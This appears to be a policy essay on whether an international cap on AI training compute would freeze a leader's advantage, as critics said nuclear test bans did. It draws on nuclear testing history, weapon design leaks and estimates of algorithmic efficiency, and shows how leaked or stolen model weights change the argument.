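# Compute caps and nuclear test bans: whether stolen, leaked and published model weights undo a frozen AI lead

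## Test bans, compute caps and the charge of a frozen lead

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation a developer may use to train any one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Supporters hope a cap would slow the growth of dangerous abilities. Critics can raise an objection once made to nuclear test bans. When the nuclear powers negotiated those bans, states that had tested little or not at all complained that the bans would lock in the advantage of states that had tested a great deal. China could make the same complaint about a cap agreed with the United States, whose developers have the most capable models.

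The comparison between compute caps and nuclear test bans is weak in one obvious way, because an AI model is a file that thieves can steal, insiders can leak, competitors can imitate and its owner can publish. Whether this answers the charge that caps freeze an AI lead depends on which step of the argument it undermines, so the steps have to be laid out first.

### What a nuclear test is for, and what the treaties prohibit

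A nuclear test is the deliberate explosion of a nuclear device to find out whether it works, how much energy it releases (its yield) and how closely its parts behave as calculated. Weapons laboratories keep the test data and use them to check later designs and correct the computer codes that model a detonation. A state can build a crude bomb without a test, and the United States had not tested the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Testing matters most for compact warheads and for thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission explosion sets off a fusion reaction, because these designs leave much less room for error.

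The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it within ten days that July, according to the history in *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, and signed it in Moscow on 5 August. Early plans had aimed to ban all explosive testing, as MacDonald (2013) recalled in *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, but underground explosions stayed legal as long as the radioactive debris remained inside the testing state's borders. Hundreds of underground tests followed over the next decades.

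The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 removes the exception for underground tests. Each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (draft text quoted by Outlook India) and to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. Because the treaty bans only nuclear explosions, computer simulation stays legal, and so do subcritical tests, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium or uranium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

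The treaty opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996, and China was the second country to sign, after the United States, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, which has not happened. An encyclopedia article, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*, lists the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea among the states that have not ratified.

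### Weights, compute and what a cap would limit

The AI models behind chatbots and coding agents consist mostly of numbers, called model weights, and a comparatively short program that combines those numbers with the user's input. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run a vast quantity of text and other data through it and adjust the weights a little at a time until its predictions improve. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable chips can run the model. At two bytes per number, a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

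Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, C comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the finished model takes only about 2 × N operations per token. The example model would have to process some 30 trillion tokens before its use had cost as much arithmetic as its training. Inference compute means the chips and energy that go into running a trained model. It is small for one answer, and very large for a company serving millions of people or a state running huge numbers of AI agents at once.

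A compute cap sets a maximum for C. Under an illustrative cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer could still train a model with 100 billion weights, but on about a sixth of the data. Proposals differ on the number and on what else they restrict. The simplest cap does not restrict models that developers finished before it took effect, the inference compute they spend on those models, or research into getting more ability out of the same amount of compute.

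Developers release models in two main ways. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only as a service, by sending in questions and receiving answers. Outsiders can still train their own models on those answers, a practice known as distillation.

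A training run produces a working model that costs almost nothing to copy. A nuclear test, by contrast, destroys the device and leaves data, and the state must still build its warheads from scarce materials.

### The complaint as China and India made it

China had not yet exploded a nuclear device when its government attacked the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 31 July 1963, six days after the negotiators initialled the text. The government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", according to Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963), a report by a magazine hostile to Beijing. The Chinese government said the three nuclear powers wanted to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly" and to tie the hands of every peace-loving country under nuclear threat. It also objected that the treaty separated an end to testing from an end to nuclear weapons, and so made it legal for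 the three powers to keep making, stockpiling and using them.

The statement also made a more technical point, which the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) picked out. The statement quoted the Soviet diplomat Kuznetsov, who had argued in Geneva only a year earlier that a partial ban would give the West a one-sided military advantage, because the United States could keep improving its weapons underground. Beijing still held this view, though Moscow had since abandoned it. On this view the treaty was worse than a freeze, since the leading powers could keep advancing while newcomers could not.

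China proposed a much wider ban. It called on all countries to prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons "completely, thoroughly, totally and resolutely", in Peking Review's (1963) English text. The first steps included an end to all tests, even underground ones, and a ban on importing or exporting nuclear weapons "or the technical data needed for their manufacture", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. If other states had accepted only the test ban and the trade ban, China's proposal would have stopped states without tests of their own from learning from states that had them. The trade ban made sense for China only if the leading nuclear states also gave up their weapons.

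On 5 September 1963, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, said that weaker states could choose either "to sign and to bind up one's own hands and feet" or to refuse, and then face nuclear blackmail and be called warmongers (translated by the Wilson Center, 1963).

The Soviet government replied in August that China was not ready to produce nuclear arms "in any quantity" and that two or three bombs would merely exhaust its economy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. This is a serious answer to the charge of freezing a lead, because a ban does not hold back a state that could not have caught up anyway. But the forecast proved poor, at least for a first bomb. The American negotiator Averell Harriman reported that Khrushchev expected it to be "a long, long time" before China had any nuclear capacity of importance, according to Taiwan Review. China exploded its first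 bomb less than fifteen months later, on 16 October 1964. Its government repeated the charge of monopoly that day and declared, in the text held by the Wilson Center (1964), that China "is forced to conduct nuclear tests".

India's position in 1996 was different, because it had tested only one device, in 1974. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, addressed the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which was negotiating the comprehensive ban. The United Nations press summary *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) mostly paraphrases, but it quotes her as saying that the treaty seemed "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by the needs of disarmament. She argued that it had become only a tool against horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to more states, and did nothing serious about existing arsenals.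 She said India could not accept that some countries relied on nuclear weapons for their security while denying that right to others.

"Technological preferences" referred to subcritical tests and computer simulation. India wanted the negotiators to strike the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover these methods, Outlook India reported. They are most useful to laboratories that can check their codes against a long record of real explosions. Iran's representative, Sirous Nasseri, made the same objection on the same morning. India had already submitted three working papers in early 1996. According to the Acronym Institute, they asked for explicit language against the qualitative improvement of weapons and tied the treaty to a timetable for disarmament.

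When India rejected the draft on 20 August, the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India's complaint "insincere" and said that it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option (RFE/RL, 1996). India tested again in 1998, which supports his claim about its motive. But a freeze would hurt a state that intends to test, so the motive is not evidence against the complaint. It does give negotiators a reason to doubt that India would have signed a wider ban.

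### Frozen inequality and legal discrimination

Both governments mixed two charges that a treaty drafter has to keep apart. One is frozen inequality, where a treaty imposes the same rule on every party but hurts some more because they start further behind. The other is legal discrimination, where the treaty's text gives some parties rights that it withholds from others.

The clearest case of legal discrimination in nuclear arms control is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and every other party renounces such weapons. The test bans have no such clause. The United States and India would take on an identical duty under the 1996 treaty, which does not forbid any party to own a bomb. Ghose's words about a right denied to others therefore fit the wider nuclear order better than the 1996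 draft, but the charge of "technological preferences" is about frozen inequality and applies directly to the draft.

Some delegates did find specific provisions of the treaty legally discriminatory. Nasseri rejected any permanent place on its Executive Council for states with nuclear weapons or relevant capabilities. Mexico's Antonio de Icaza, who was moderating the talks on entry into force, warned that requiring ratification by particular states could look discriminatory because it gave their interests more weight than those of others. India was one of the states whose ratification might be required, but it did not want that status, and Ghose refused any language that would affect India's sovereign right to stay out of the treaty.

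The same distinction applies to compute caps. A single ceiling for every developer in every country is open only to the charge of freezing inequality. A treaty that let named states license larger training runs, or denied them to everyone else, would explicitly discriminate. Negotiators can remove discrimination by rewriting a clause, but frozen inequality ends only if capabilities spread. A stolen or published model can spread capabilities, but it doesn't change the treaty's terms.

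### The argument in four premises

Set out formally, the charge of frozen inequality against a test ban or a compute cap runs as follows:

1. The banned activity is the main source of new capability.
2. The leader keeps what it has already learned.
3. The trailing power cannot get it another way.
4. What the leader keeps stays valuable.

Conclusion: the ban freezes the lead.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Premise 1 fails if some permitted activity also produces new capability. The trailing power may then use that activity to catch up, or the leader may use it to pull further ahead. China feared that the leaders would pull ahead through underground testing, and India feared that they would do so through simulation. A cap on training compute raises the same worry, because research into better methods would continue under it.

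Premise 2 held in both nuclear cases because neither treaty required anyone to destroy test data or dismantle a warhead. A cap that applied only to new training runs would likewise let owners keep their existing models. The premise would fail if an agreement made the leader delete or share its best models.

Premise 3 depends on "get" meaning to hold the capability without anyone's permission. The Soviet Union told China in 1963 that the Soviet nuclear shield already protected it. China was not persuaded, and a paper in the Wilson Center archive lists among its main arguments that socialist countries could not depend on the nuclear power of one socialist state. Protection that an ally could withdraw did not count as having the capability. Access to a closed model has the same defect, because the company that runs it, or that company's government, can cut a customer off.

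Premise 4 concerns how long a lead keeps its value. A lead in something that soon loses its value is hardly worth freezing. AI models now lose value quickly, largely because better ones replace them, so a cap that slowed the release of better models would also slow that loss.

Stolen, leaked and published weights challenge premise 3. A thief who copies the weights has the same model as its developer, and an open-weight release gives the model to everyone at once. Distillation challenges the premise less directly, because it produces an imitation. Spies stole nuclear secrets too, but a state that received a bomb design still had to make the plutonium and build the bomb. Copying could also help a trailing state more under a cap than in an open race. A state that always gets the leader's models a year late stays a year behind while the leader keeps advancing. If a cap stops the leader, that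 state catches up a year later, provided the lead consists of the weights. Some of the lead may instead depend on the chips that run the model and the people who know how to train the next one, and copying the weights provides neither.

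## What the test bans preserved, and how nuclear design knowledge spread anyway

Whether the test bans froze a nuclear lead depends first on how much more some states had tested than others. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 tests by eight states, 85 per cent of them by the United States and the Soviet Union.

| State | Tests | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
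| United States | 1,030 | July 1945 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | February 1960 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | October 1964 | July 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | October 2006 | September 2017 |
| India | 3 | May 1974 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | May 1998 |

The American total rises to 1,054 when it includes the 24 joint tests with Britain. Simultaneous explosions count as one test, so the five devices India detonated in May 1998 count as two tests.

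China complained in 1963 that a partial ban would let the leading nuclear powers keep advancing, and the yearly test figures support this. After that year the United States carried out another 683 tests and the Soviet Union another 494, all underground. The treaty did not hold China back either, because China refused to sign it. China carried out all 45 of its tests after 1963, 23 of them in the atmosphere. The comprehensive ban has had more effect, although it is still not in force. None of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers has announced a nuclear test since July 1996.

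### What a test buys

A laboratory cannot work out from theory alone exactly how a new bomb will behave. The basic physics is well established, but a detonation involves so many interacting processes that even the largest computer codes omit some of them. Designers explained the consequences to two sociologists, MacKenzie and Spinardi, who recount them in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The version in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff.

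Designers use past explosions to estimate some quantities in the codes, because nobody can derive them from theory. They run the code on an old test, compare the predicted yield with the measured one, and adjust the code until it fits. A prediction within 25 per cent of the actual yield counted as pretty good. "No new code is used until it predicts the results of previous tests", one designer said. Old test data therefore stay useful for decades.

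This record matters most for small thermonuclear warheads because their fission stage relies on boosting, in which a little fusion fuel, injected as the detonation begins, releases extra neutrons that speed up the fission. Laboratories cannot easily study boosting without a nuclear explosion, because the fusion starts only once fission is under way. If the boost is too weak, the fission stage may not ignite the fusion stage, leaving the warhead with a small fraction of its intended yield.

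A simple fission bomb is much easier to get right without a test. South Africa built six uranium bombs of the same general type as the one dropped on Hiroshima and never tested any of them. Plutonium is harder to use because explosives have to compress it very evenly from all sides, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that every national programme after the American one seems to have succeeded at its first test. Skipping that test after the same careful work would have been a risk, though apparently not an enormous one.

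In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California tested whether young physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets could design a bomb from published literature. The National Security Archive (2025) has documented this Nth Country Experiment from declassified papers. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in the spring of 1964, and Robert Selden joined them a year later. They chose plutonium, partly because it was the more interesting problem. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or truck. James Frank, a veteran designer at the laboratory, told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

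The physicists considered their fission design credible without a test, but they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Nobody built the device, and the team had Livermore's computers and came from the top quartile of American physics graduates, so the experiment does not prove that any small state could have done the same. It does support the view that a test ban does more to stop arsenals from becoming more sophisticated than to stop countries from getting bombs.

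A state also learns far more from its first few tests than from later ones. China built its hydrogen bomb without foreign help, through three tests in 1966 and 1967 described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), and the last of these was only the sixth Chinese test of any kind. In most of its thousand tests, the United States was refining weapons that already worked. An equal ban on all further tests therefore hurts the newcomer more, because the newcomer loses the tests it would have learned most from. This is the best argument for India's position in 1996.

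### The last tests and the move to simulation

In 1995 and 1996, France and China acted as if they believed a test ban would freeze whatever capability they had. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) reports that both announced during the negotiations that they needed more tests before accepting a ban. France conducted five tests in 1995 and one more in January 1996, despite protests across the Pacific. President Jacques Chirac said the series would confirm a new warhead and give French laboratories the data they needed to rely on simulation afterwards.

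China tested twice in 1995 and twice in 1996 because it wanted to develop smaller and more powerful warheads before it lost the chance to test them. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999) estimates the yields at 40 to 150 kilotons for the first test, 20 to 80 for each of the next two and 1 to 5 for the last, on 29 July 1996. Eight weeks later, China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It had called the first test ban a fraud, but by now it had enough data to accept the second, or at least thought the remaining disadvantage worth bearing.

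The United States had already stopped testing. Its laboratories had used a method that The National Interest's *Nuclear Test Ban* calls "cut and try". They designed a device, built it, exploded it and ran more tests to find the causes of any failures. The stockpile stewardship programme, which Congress ordered in 1993, replaced that method. Staff dismantle sample warheads each year to check for corrosion, cracks and other signs of ageing. They photograph mock implosions with powerful X-ray machines, run subcritical experiments under the Nevada desert, and use giant lasers to create small fusion reactions. Supercomputers combine the results with the old test data to predict whether each type of warhead would still work. After three decades of this work, further explosions would add only incrementally to what the laboratories know, according to the Stimson Center's *The Chapter on US Nuclear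 Testing Must be Closed*.

Stewardship supports India's 1996 complaint about simulation. China can build lasers and supercomputers too, but its test record is far shorter than America's and comes from poorer instruments, as the German research institute SWP (2026) points out. Some American supporters of the treaty have recommended it because it would freeze this lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) quotes Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, as saying that the most important reason to ratify was to "stop other countries from improving their arsenals".

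The same reasoning returned in October 2025, when President Donald Trump announced on social media that the United States would resume nuclear weapons testing. Four days later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under way involved no nuclear explosions (Losey 2025, *Experts*). Analysts warned that China would gain most if the moratorium collapsed. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said an "asymmetry in test data" had annoyed officials in Beijing, according to The Week's *Should the US resume nuclear testing?*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* reaches the same conclusion. The argument suits opponents of American tests, but the imbalance in the number of tests is real whether China's total is 45 or 47, the figure Williams gives.

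Small secret tests would probably not close the gap. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. Even if the accusation is true, very low-yield explosions probably do not make their weapons more effective, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It cites the US National Academies, which found in 2012 that such tests were unlikely to take Russia beyond what it had learned from its earlier explosions.

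How much China lacks is less certain. *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* (Zhang, 2025) uses new Chinese-language sources and concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than most analysts had assumed. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, Zhang describes two advanced warheads that China had developed and tested by 1996. One, tested in 1992, weighed 210 kilograms and yielded 425 kilotons. If this is right, 45 tests were enough to produce a compact modern warhead, and the ban froze a smaller gap than the test counts suggest.

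### Skill that documents do not carry

A trailing state might also catch up by obtaining the leader's designs. MacKenzie and Spinardi gave the best-known reason to doubt that having the designs would be enough. They argued that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge as well as on explicit knowledge, such as diagrams and equations, that people can write down and copy. People cannot fully put tacit knowledge into words, as with their example of riding a bicycle, and mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also argued that the tacit knowledge behind bomb design fades when nobody practises it.

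Part of their evidence comes from the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later, the laboratory employed about 3,000 technical staff. The physics had been largely sound, but the staff had to learn how to cast explosives without bubbles, mould plutonium and fire many detonators at the same instant.

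Weapon designers in the late 1980s still described their work as an art. A recruit with a good physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and given up. By one estimate, the United States then had only about fifty good designers.

If this is right, the leader may also lose some of what it has learned. The United States observed a voluntary test moratorium from 1958 to 1961, and several people who had worked through it told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their colleagues came to trust the computer codes too much as older staff left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many American weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a break of about two generations might in a limited sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons,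 so that a state wanting them back would have to redo much of the original work even if it had the old documents. A permanent test ban would thus weaken the leader's skill as well as stop the trailing state from acquiring it, though stewardship exists partly to prevent that loss.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves raised several good objections to the argument. One was that many of the designers they interviewed opposed a test ban and had an interest in saying that documents and computers were not enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that neither the laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied the role of judgement.

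A more serious difficulty is that every national programme had to produce its own fissile material while it designed its bomb. A programme that took nine years may have spent most of them waiting for plutonium or enriched uranium, so its length is weak evidence of how hard the design was. The designers' testimony also concerned advanced warheads, where small errors matter most. Three of the four states that followed the United States from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had, which counts against the view that tacit skill explains the whole American lead.

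Newcomers also have other advantages over the first nuclear weapons programmes. They know that a bomb is possible, so early failures don't make them doubt it. Nuclear power stations train people to handle fissile material, and conventional weapons work teaches them about shaped explosions. Much of the equipment that the first programmes had to invent is now for sale. Iraq bought a great deal of it before 1991 but still had no finished design when inspectors arrived after the Gulf War. The inspectors blamed a shortage of skilled people, but Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 had also forced Iraq onto a harder route to fissile material.

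It is reasonable to conclude that the need for tacit knowledge slows a newcomer down without stopping it. A state also needs many other things to build its first weapon. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists fissile material, processing plants, money, computing power and institutions able to run a large project among them.

### What happened when designs leaked

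Several states have obtained another state's nuclear design work, so some of the effects of a leak are known. The most famous leaker was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos as a member of the British mission. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, already had another design under way, but he and his colleagues decided it was safer to copy a bomb that had worked.

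The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton later said that the information from Fuchs "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because Soviet scientists had to repeat the calculations and experiments anyway, though he had an obvious reason to play down a spy's share in his own achievement. The Soviet team also saved effort by pursuing fewer alternatives than the Americans had, since it knew which ones worked. The historian David Holloway thought that without espionage the first Soviet bomb would have come in 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949. Two or three years mattered a great deal at the start of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union still spent much of the four years building an atomic industry, which Fuchs could not supply.

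Britain had an even better start. More than twenty members of its mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to spare Britain the same work. Britain still took five years. Its team knew very well what the finished bomb should look like but much less about how to make it. For instance, nobody knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. A shortage of money and staff caused part of the delay, so Britain's experience is only a rough measure of how much having a design helps.

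James Frank, the designer who assessed the Nth Country bomb, thought Americans had always overrated blueprints. He told officials that after the war many people believed there was a secret that someone could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He thought stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. His own laboratory's experiment also supports the view that blueprints were overrated, because three physicists produced a workable design without them in about three years. A leaked design for a simple bomb therefore cannot save a competent state much more time than that.

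Nobody could have derived the design of the W88, one of the most compact American thermonuclear warheads, from library research. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American warheads, including the W88. Some of the evidence came from a Chinese document, dated 1988, that an informant had given to the CIA in 1995. The committee concluded that the thefts had put China's knowledge of thermonuclear weapon design on a par with America's.

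American intelligence agencies had been more cautious a month earlier. They agreed that Chinese spies had obtained classified information and that this had probably sped up China's work. But they did not know whether China had any blueprints, and thought it had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. They could not tell how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much from publications, conferences and its own research. In December 1999, scholars including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky published an assessment at Stanford University arguing that the committee had not supported its strongest claims.

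The critics have the stronger argument. China kept testing small warheads until July 1996, long after the alleged theft, even though the tests did it considerable diplomatic harm. It would have had less reason to test if stolen documents could have replaced explosions. Zhang describes a 425-kiloton warhead with a round fission stage, whereas the W88's is reportedly not round, so at least that warhead was not a simple copy. Chinese designers may still have learned from espionage which ideas were worth testing, which would have been valuable with only a few tests left.

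American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the plans of one of its own weapons, a uranium missile warhead it had exploded in 1966. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an account in which Pakistan still needed several years to master the implosion system. One official remarked that having a design does not guarantee success at the first attempt.

The same design seems to have spread further through A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold nuclear technology abroad. When Libya gave up its weapons programme at the end of 2003, it handed over design papers it had received from the network, some of them in Chinese. Experts matched the papers to the 1966 warhead, although parts of the design were missing. Libya told international inspectors that it had done nothing with the papers. It had not produced any highly enriched uranium, so even a complete set of plans would not have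 given it a bomb.

### Which parts of the lead escaped

Designs crossed borders repeatedly, but in almost every case fissile material was the larger obstacle. A handful of people designed the Nth Country team's bomb, but the team estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, in 1960s dollars, and a stolen design would not have removed that expense. Similarly, a state with a copied AI model would still need chips to run it.

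Test data are information, so a thief could in principle copy them. In 1993 and 1994 Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, copied American weapons codes onto portable tapes. He later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets, but prosecutors never showed that he had passed the tapes to anyone. There is no public evidence that any state has stolen another's test record on a large scale. Britain has tested no more often than China, but under a 1958 agreement the United States has shared test data with it and helps it design warheads. Britain keeps this advantage only as long as the two governments remain on good terms.

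India has no such partner, and its hydrogen bomb is probably the clearest example of what the test ban froze. The Indian government says it successfully exploded one in May 1998. K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who helped organise the tests, said in 2009 that the device fell well short of its intended yield, but other Indian officials rejected his claim. Another explosion would settle the question, but India has observed its own moratorium on testing since 1998.

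## When a cap on training compute freezes a lead, and when it does not

A compute cap could leave a trailing power in India's position, but only if negotiators set it below what the leading power has already used for training. A higher cap has nearly the opposite effect, because the leader reaches it first and has to stop.

### A ceiling above, at or below the leader's best model

Suppose that the leader's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that the cap is ten times higher, at 10²⁷. Both powers may keep training larger models until they reach the cap. The leader will probably get there first, and the trailing power may then continue until it catches up. How soon it catches up depends mostly on its supply of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 H100s, a widely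 used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, could perform 10²² FLOP of training in about a week. At that rate, 16,000 of them would need 73 days to repeat the leader's run and two years for a run at the cap. A state that cannot buy or make enough chips will stay behind with or without a treaty.

If the cap is exactly 10²⁶ operations, the trailing power is allowed to repeat the leader's largest run, but the leader can't exceed it. The leader can still train new models of that size with methods that get more ability out of the same number of operations. Its lead in training therefore shrinks to those methods, and disappears once the trailing power learns them too.

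A cap of 10²⁴ is a hundredth of the compute the leader has already used to train a model. If the treaty lets the leader keep that model, the trailing power is forbidden to train one with as much compute. The nearest nuclear precedent is probably the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both had already tested much larger warheads, and neither had to give them up. Scher and colleagues cite that treaty as a precedent for numerical caps, although it bound only the two leaders.

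A trailing power may find it hard to tell which kind of cap it is being offered, because leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use for training. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the amount. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have left Anthropic plenty of room, even though it might sound like a limit at the frontier.

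### How long the gap would last

Even under a low cap, the trailing power can catch up eventually if researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Let C be the training compute of the leader's model, K the cap and g the yearly efficiency gain, so that g = 3 means developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability. After t years, a run at the cap achieves as much as K × gᵗ operations would have achieved with the methods behind the leader's model. The new model matches the old one when K × gᵗ = C, which gives

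t = ln(C / K) / ln(g)

If a hypothetical leader has a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, new training runs are capped at 10²⁴ FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a rival under the cap would need ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years, to match that model. Raising the cap tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, would halve the wait.

The threefold gain, which Scher and colleagues rely on, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the time it takes for the necessary compute to halve at about 2 to 22 months, so the wait in the example could be anywhere from thirteen months to twelve years.

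More recent estimates are mostly higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, puts the gain at several-fold a year and "possibly even ten times or more". It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by a factor of nearly ten. Aigazine's *AI training compute efficiency is growing up to 10x per year* reports two sets of figures from 2025, one with central estimates of three to eight times a year and the other with a central estimate of about ten. At these rates, the trailing power in the example would wait about two to four years.

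One experiment suggests a longer wait. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes training small models (up to 10¹⁹ FLOP) with the typical model designs and training data of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, and the wait grows to seven years.

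| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Wait to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model | Wait to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | research stops | no end | no end |
| 1.9 | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 8 | top of a 2025 range in Aigazine | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | high estimate from Epoch AI | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

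All the waits in the table assume a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Small experiments may understate the gain for large models, but gains may also slow under a cap. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, who study the economics of computing, found in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most efficiency gains of the past decade came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. They attribute less than a tenfold gain in total to innovations that help runs of every size equally. Some of the apparent improvement in methods may therefore be a benefit of scale, which a fixed cap would cut off. Except for the small-model rate, the rates in the table come from years when leading developers kept increasing their training runs, so they are probably too high for a world with a low cap.

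The formula also assumes that the trailing power starts with the leader's methods. If its methods are a year behind, it waits a year longer. Even after the trailing power matches the leader's old model, the leader stays ahead if it has meanwhile found better methods and kept them secret, because the new models it trains at the cap will also be better. The leader may find those methods sooner, since it can use its old model for the research and perhaps has more chips to run it on.

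A treaty body could prolong the wait without mentioning existing models by lowering the cap each year to offset efficiency gains. If it divides the cap by s each year, the formula's denominator becomes ln(g / s). Halving the cap every year would lengthen the wait from 4.2 years to 11.4. Cutting it to a third every year would cancel the threefold gain, and the trailing power would never catch up by training.

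### Why a copy is worth more when the frontier stands still

Without a cap on training compute, a stolen model soon falls behind. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute used in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold efficiency gain, this is equivalent to 12 to 15 times as much compute every year. A stolen copy of the best model would therefore be behind the frontier by more than a factor of ten in effective compute a year later.

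Progress has also sped up since the first half of this decade. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of many capability tests began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. By the end of 2026, successive frontier models were months or even weeks apart. Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model at the time.

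A cap at the leader's level stops training compute from growing. The stolen model then falls behind only as fast as methods improve, which in the example is by a factor of three a year instead of 12 to 15. If methods stop improving too, the stolen model stays level with the best model that anyone is allowed to train.

The effect is greatest when the cap is low and existing models stay legal. A copy of the leader's 10²⁶ FLOP model would then remain better than anything even the leader could newly train under a 10²⁴ cap for the whole 4.2 years. A single theft or publication would give the trailing power a better model than years of permitted training could. A low cap is therefore worst for a trailing power that has no copy, but much less of a burden for one that has or expects to get one. It also gives every trailing state a stronger reason to steal, and the leader a stronger reason to guard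 its weights, since the leader can no longer make up for a theft by soon releasing a better model.

### What two treaty drafts would do with existing models

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt development of AI more capable than people. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission.

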